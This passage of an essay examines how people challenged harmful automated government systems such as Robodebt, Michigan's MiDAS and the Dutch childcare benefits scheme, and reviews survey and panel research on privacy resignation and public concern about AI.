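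People had to register to get a share of the agreed settlement, and about 125,000 did (SBS). That is roughly 300 times the number of debts that reached the tribunal, so most people who stayed silent while the scheme was running can't have done so because they thought they owed the money. Claiming a share is much easier than fighting a debt alone, and the difference suggests that cost and the lack of a good way to challenge debts had deterred many people.

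Still, 125,000 is less than a quarter of the 526,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the rest may have moved again, wanted nothing more to do with Centrelink, or thought the likely payment too small (the proposed fixed payments started at A$350).

### Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between workers' claims and employers' records. The system sent questionnaires, in some cases to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits. A later state review of about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong, and some estimates put the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. Lawyers and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court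 in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automated findings that year. Victims had to wait until 2022 for the Michigan Supreme Court to rule, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that they could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

The Arkansas system set the number of hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but the system sorted people into groups based on an assessment. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody at the state could explain such cuts to the people affected. Legal Aid of Arkansas brought the clients together and sued the state, and the court invalidated the system.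 The state gave it up after about three years. It paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs and nothing to hundreds of others with similar losses.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for counting foreign nationality as a sign of risk. But much of the harm came from how officials and judges applied the law. A missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually connected the individual cases. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht*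 ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It also promised victims €30,000 each.

### Why one case took days and the others years

| System | Affected | Who turned complaints into a collective challenge | From first harm to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | About 280,000 grades | Students, education unions, the press | 4 days |
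| Michigan's MiDAS | About 40,000 people | Lawyers and a trade union | About 2 years |
| Arkansas home care | At least hundreds of people | Legal aid lawyers | About 3 years |
| Robodebt | About 526,000 people | Legal aid lawyers, then a class-action firm | About 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents | A lawyer, journalists, two politicians | About 7 years from the start of the risk model |

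England differs from the other four cases in almost every respect, so these cases can't show which difference mattered most, but they are evidence against some simple explanations.

England's students all received their grades on the same morning, and each could compare the result with what a teacher had expected. That surely helped them protest together. Robodebt's victims got their letters over several years, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. But Robodebt was a national scandal within four months of the mass mailings, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. A sudden, visible loss may better explain how soon people object publicly than how soon a government gives in.

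How the public saw the victims probably mattered too. Nobody had accused the students of anything, and they had parents and teachers in every constituency. The Australian government had introduced Robodebt alongside a crackdown on welfare fraud, and one minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". People who receive a debt letter in that climate may be too ashamed to mention it, and if they do, others may assume they cheated. Michigan and the Netherlands also accused their victims of fraud. But sympathetic victims did not guarantee a quick challenge. Arkansas did not accuse its clients of fraud, and they were disabled people who had lost help with basic tasks, yet they waited about three years.

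How much the government stood to lose seems at least as important. England's ministers already had a full set of teachers' grades that they could issue at once, and the university admissions deadline gave them reason to act quickly. Changing the grades cost the Treasury little. Robodebt, however, was the largest part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and Arkansas had to devise another way of allocating care. A protest as large as the students' might have made those governments back down sooner, but they had much stronger reasons to keep their systems.

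The burden of proof also delayed challenges. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, the agency could raise or uphold a debt because a person had not replied or had not found a document. The less people contested, the more debts the agency could report, and its figures would have looked like evidence of widespread cheating. Victims also had to search for old payslips before they could consider whether the method was lawful, and an appeal over one person's payslips doesn't question the method.

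Lawyers and journalists helped challenge the systems in all five cases, but an early challenge did not guarantee a quick result. Carney's first ruling against Robodebt came more than two and a half years before the government's concession. The Australian and Dutch schemes lasted even though critics kept objecting. It is harder to tell whether the victims became less willing to object, because the 0.05% figure covers Robodebt's entire duration. A yearly count of appeals by people with one debt and people with several would be much more useful.

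### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Johnson and colleagues looked for patterns in 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, in fields from policing to chatbots. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. In most of these cases, the owner chose to stop. When owners made a public statement, they often mentioned the harm. Courts and regulators also ended some systems, but this always took much longer, often years. In a dispute over home care in Idaho, the clients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts.

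Owners withdrew consumer products faster than organisations withdrew systems they used to judge other people. A chatbot's users know that it exists and can post its answers online, and its owner can switch it off without disturbing much else. People scored by a public agency may not know about the score, and the agency may have built other procedures around it. Publicity also mattered. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child-welfare reports shortly after an Associated Press investigation, although the pilot had already run for four years. Owners were less likely to fix or abandon a system when they dealt with critics privately.

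Robodebt's private hearings and cancelled debts fit that last pattern. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level welfare rulings, which would let people draw on earlier successful appeals in their own. It also asked the government to consider legal aid's public-interest work when deciding legal aid funding.

Johnson and colleagues relied on public sources, so they may have missed reasons for abandonment that owners did not announce, such as cost. They also counted a system as abandoned if even one place had dropped it, so it could still be in use elsewhere. The predictive-policing company PredPol, for example, kept selling its product after Los Angeles stopped using it. Most organisations did not review the decisions their algorithm had already made.

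A more serious limit of all case histories, including the five above, is that they tend to leave out systems nobody challenged. Johnson and colleagues could study only systems that somebody had campaigned against, and they preferred cases with plenty of public documents. Suppose 1,000 systems cause serious harm, 40 of them provoke a campaign and organisations abandon 24. Campaigns then succeed 60% of the time, but only 2.4% of the harmful systems are abandoned. If exposure had completely worn down a system's victims, there would probably be no lawsuit or inquiry to study. Robodebt might have gone on longer if the government had agreed to pay Amato interest. A fairer sample would start with a list of the systems that agencies use, choose some at random, and check their decisions for errors whether or not anyone had complained.

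### What people learn from a welfare office

People who fail to get results from one agency may also stop expecting them from the rest of government. In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss looked for this effect in interviews with clients of two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) gave cash to poor families, mostly single mothers, and Social Security Disability Insurance paid workers who had become disabled.

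AFDC clients had caseworkers who could summon them, ask intrusive questions and cut off their money. Many concluded that complaining was useless or dangerous. Disability clients usually had to contact the agency first, but they found that it responded when they did. Both groups tended to assume that government as a whole worked like the office they knew. In national survey data, AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients were not.

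This resembles Gaventa's account of repeated defeat, except that most of Soss's clients had not lost an open dispute. Routine dealings with the agency had discouraged them from starting one. If dealing with automated agencies has the same effect, a person who gets no answer about a debt might later decide not to appeal a medical denial or vote in an election. Studies of a single appeals system would miss this wider effect.

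However, the two groups differed before they applied. Disability insurance requires a work record, and people with steadier working lives may already have expected more from officials. In *From Policy to Polity*, Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2010) followed low-income parents in 20 American cities over time and concluded that such differences did not explain away the effects. Programmes that supervised their clients closely tended to discourage civic and political participation, while those that gave clients a say tended to encourage it. Dealing with an agency can apparently build people's confidence as well as teach them that acting is futile.

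Studies of punishment offer stronger tests of cause and effect, but their results are mixed. Ariel White's *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?* (2019) used the random assignment of minor criminal cases to courtrooms in a large Texas county, where some courtrooms jailed more people than others. A short jail sentence lowered first-time defendants' turnout at the next election by several percentage points, with the drop concentrated among Black defendants. But in *Does Incarceration Reduce Voting?* (2017), Gerber, Huber and colleagues found that the apparent effect of prison in Pennsylvania shrank sharply, and in some analyses vanished, once they accounted for differences between people who went to prison and people who did not. People who are jailed can also lose their jobs and homes, which may keep them from voting regardless of what they think of the government.

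None of these studies involved automated decisions. Robodebt would be a good case for testing the effect, because its income averaging gave false debts to some people and not others, partly depending on how evenly they had been paid. Researchers could compare people who had earned the same amount in a year and spent the same time on benefits, but whose pay patterns had led to different debts. If those with false debts later voted less, or were slower to challenge other agencies, the experience had probably discouraged them. It might also have made people angrier and more active. The party that won the 2022 election had promised an inquiry into Robodebt, so people who never appealed a debt could still vote for an investigation.

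## Surveys of resignation and opposition over time

Appeal records miss people who have stopped contesting decisions about themselves but still want the system changed. Surveys can find them by asking what people want as well as what they expect. However, most of the questions pollsters have repeated over the years concern personal data or AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

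### Wanting control without expecting it

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

Turow, Hennessy and Draper measured resignation in a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users, published as *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers know about them online and that they had "come to accept" that they had little. Penn Today's *Penn Study* quotes the two statements. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed with both. In 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues put almost the same statements to 2,014 adults for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies'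 Use of Their Data* (2023), and 74% agreed with both.

This measure covers only attitudes, so someone who has deleted half her apps and is suing a data broker could still agree with both statements. Since 91% of respondents in 2022 wanted control, the result mostly reflects how many people think they lack it. Only 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data, a view closer to giving up.

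Turow and his co-authors argue that most people who hand over data for discounts are resigned, while marketers say these people have accepted a fair trade. If resignation led people to accept the deal, it should be more common among those who accept. But in 2015, 57% of those who would let a supermarket track their purchases in return for discounts were resigned, almost the same as the 58% in the whole sample. In 2022, 47% would take a similar deal, and 81% of them were resigned, which implies about 68% among everyone else. Most people who turned the deal down were therefore resigned too, so resignation does not stop people from refusing.

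The argument that companies encourage resignation is plausible. In 2022, 73% of respondents said they had no time to keep up with ways of controlling their data, and only 44% knew that a website with a "privacy policy" may still share their information without permission. But these surveys did not compare companies that make control easy with companies that make it hard. *Privy* (2026) offers some evidence on the effect of making control easier. It describes a tool that guides people through using their privacy rights with a particular service. Participants who had struggled alone often completed the same tasks with the tool and became more confident.

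Some of what looks like resignation may come from the effort of using the controls, and making them easier would reduce it. This would do less for people who have correctly concluded that the controls achieve little. In 2015, the people who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned.

### Cynicism in Germany

In *Privacy Cynicism* (2016), Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini studied a related attitude among German internet users. They describe privacy cynicism as a way of coping that lets people keep using online services despite serious concerns. Cynical users still distrust the company and have only found a way to excuse their own use of its services, which differs from coming to like an imposed rule.

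The same researchers later developed a questionnaire that measures mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation separately (*Data Capitalism and the User*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, 2020). They gave it to 1,008 Germans in 2017. According to a summary by Grant (2021), powerlessness was the most common of the four, and resignation, the sense that protecting oneself is futile, was the least common. People who were more concerned about privacy also did more to protect it, so many Germans evidently took precautions even though they felt they had little power.

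People who had experienced a threat to their privacy tended to be more cynical. Bad experiences may make people cynical, but cynical people may also be more likely to notice and remember threats, and a single survey can't show which came first.

### Repeated samples

The apparent rapid rise in resignation among Americans, from 58% in 2015 to 74% in 2022, may partly reflect differences between the two surveys. The first used telephone interviews, while 95% of respondents in the second answered online. The wording also changed, from "come to accept" to "come to believe". Someone who believed she had little control but refused to accept it could agree only with the second version.

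Other surveys suggest the opposite. In 2019, 81% of Americans felt they had little or no control over the data companies collect, as Abril (2019) reported in *Americans to Companies*. By May 2023, the figure had fallen to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), a survey of 5,101 adults. Yet over the same period, the share who said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data rose from 59% to 67%.

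A UK government survey has repeatedly asked whether people agree with the statement "I have control over who uses my data and how". RTA's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* reports that trust and optimism about data practices grew between 2022 and 2024. This could mean that people have got used to data collection, or that organisations have treated their data better. Telling which would require comparing the survey results with a record of how organisations behaved.

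Polls over a longer period also suggest that concern has not steadily declined. Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021), in *Ctrl-Shift*, cite polls in which the share of Americans concerned about threats to privacy rose from 64% in 1978 to 84% in 1995. After the September 2001 attacks, far more people were willing to give up civil liberties for security, but the share who were willing later fell to about its earlier level.

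All of these compare samples of the population at different times, so they can show that the total has changed but not who changed their mind. If a tenth of the population gave up hope while another tenth regained it, the total would stay the same.

### The same people over nine years

Panel studies avoid this problem by returning to the same people. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and tried to interview them again in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four rounds, 20 went through the same three stages.

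In 2014, most participants thought it reasonable for apps to ask for their contacts, photos and location. They began to resist after noticing advertisements that matched what they had just been looking at. Across the 2017 and 2020 interviews, 16 participants described saying less in public online, and 13 had tried to make the platforms' profiles of them less accurate, for example by deleting their search history. About two thirds made more use of privacy settings. By 2023, most had largely stopped resisting. One participant who had switched off important permissions in 2020 said in 2023, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all".

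This is the clearest evidence in these surveys and interviews that individuals can stop acting on their objections while still holding them. Participants were more worried in 2023 than at the start, so this doesn't look like habituation. They gave up because they saw no benefit from trying, could not tell what the software recorded, and had more and more to keep track of. Most had lost hope but still felt wronged, which fits Scott's view or an early stage of the process Gaventa describes.

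Three participants were still actively protecting themselves in 2023. One of them had suffered more than most, because somebody had used that person's stolen identity to take out a mortgage. Two others were not: one had never cared about privacy, and one had thought since the first interview that the problem could not be solved.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and judged for themselves which stage each person had reached. Three of the 20 who completed all the stages still took limited precautions. All the participants also lived through the same events, including a national privacy law in 2021 and the spread of AI chatbots from late 2022, so the effects of these events are hard to separate from those of repeated exposure. The participants gave up protecting themselves, which is different from giving up an appeal against a decision.

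In China, control is concentrated in a few "super apps" that combine messaging, payments, transport and identity services, so leaving one is very difficult. Meng and colleagues think people might feel less powerless where separate companies provide these services, but they had no such group for comparison.

The length of a study can affect its conclusions. *A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior* (2011), an earlier panel, followed Canadians from 2009 to 2011. Their distrust of social networks rose and they disclosed less about themselves, so greater concern seemed to lead to more caution. Researchers might have concluded the same about the Chinese group if they had stopped interviewing it in 2020.

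### Opinions about particular uses

In three American samples with 6,676 people in total, Goetzen and colleagues found that opinions about different uses of data moved in different directions. Between 2019 and 2020, people became less willing to accept the government collecting data about all Americans to assess who might be a terrorist. By 2021 they were also less willing than in 2019 to let DNA-testing companies share customers' data with the police. But they had become more accepting of medical research using fitness-tracker data, and of using social media data to detect mental health problems. This pattern doesn't fit a general habituation to automated judgement, which should have made people more accepting of most uses. People still distinguished between purposes after the pandemic had exposed everyone to new kinds of data collection.

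In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have twice surveyed the public about specific uses of AI, most recently in November 2024. *How do people feel about AI?* (Modhvadia, Sippy and colleagues) reports that across the two rounds, people see benefits but are increasingly concerned. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that about 90% of people had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims.

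Most people who give an opinion on welfare software are therefore reacting to a description they have just read. Claimants may have good reason to approve of software that has calculated their benefits correctly for three years, or to object to software that has stopped their payments, but they have little influence on a national average. To learn how experience changes opinions, the institutes would need to ask people who had received the software's decisions whether those decisions were right, and interview them again later.

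### Growing concern about AI as a whole

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results, and the table shows the percentage who were more concerned.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
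| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Overall concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but it had risen by 13 points among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Only about a fifth of that older group had changed in three years, as some people turned 50 and others turned 65. If the newcomers were as concerned as people aged 30 to 49 had been in 2023, and those who left were as concerned as people over 65, the turnover would have lowered the group's figure by less than three points. So quite a few people in their fifties and early sixties had probably become less worried. They may have got used to AI, or tried it and found it useful.

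The increase among young adults is harder to reconcile with adaptation. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). La Boétie would expect the generation that has lived least without a system to mind it least, and so far the opposite has happened. But today's young adults remember life before chatbots, and they can choose whether to use one, unlike people whose employer or insurer uses software to judge them.

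Trust also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. It rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which explains these opposite changes better than any difference in exposure to AI.

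### Companies in general or particular decisions

Many people want stricter rules. In the UK, 72% say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey round, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). TechRound reports that later polling for the institute found 89% support an independent regulator with the power to enforce rules.

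People can want regulation and still be resigned. In the 2022 American survey, 79% thought it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal data, and 74% were resigned. At least 53% must therefore have been in both groups. They felt they could do little about their data themselves but still wanted Congress to act.

People who call a law urgent in a survey may not vote for it or join a campaign. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports a prediction about what other people will do. The standard measure of resignation counts people as resigned only if they say they want more control, so a survey could record widespread concern in a country where almost nobody acts on it.

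Opposition to AI companies can also grow without more people contesting the decisions made about them. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 51%, while the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed barely changed. Much of the concern has little to do with such decisions, so it gives people nothing to appeal. In 2026, for example, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Similarly, people who oppose a planned data centre nearby because of its noise or water use are resisting an AI company, but they may never have contested a decision its software made about them.

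The opposite could happen if governments pass the laws that people are asking for. A strong regulator might make the public more comfortable with AI companies and so reduce general opposition. If the laws also gave people a quick and fair way to appeal, more of them might challenge the decisions they received.
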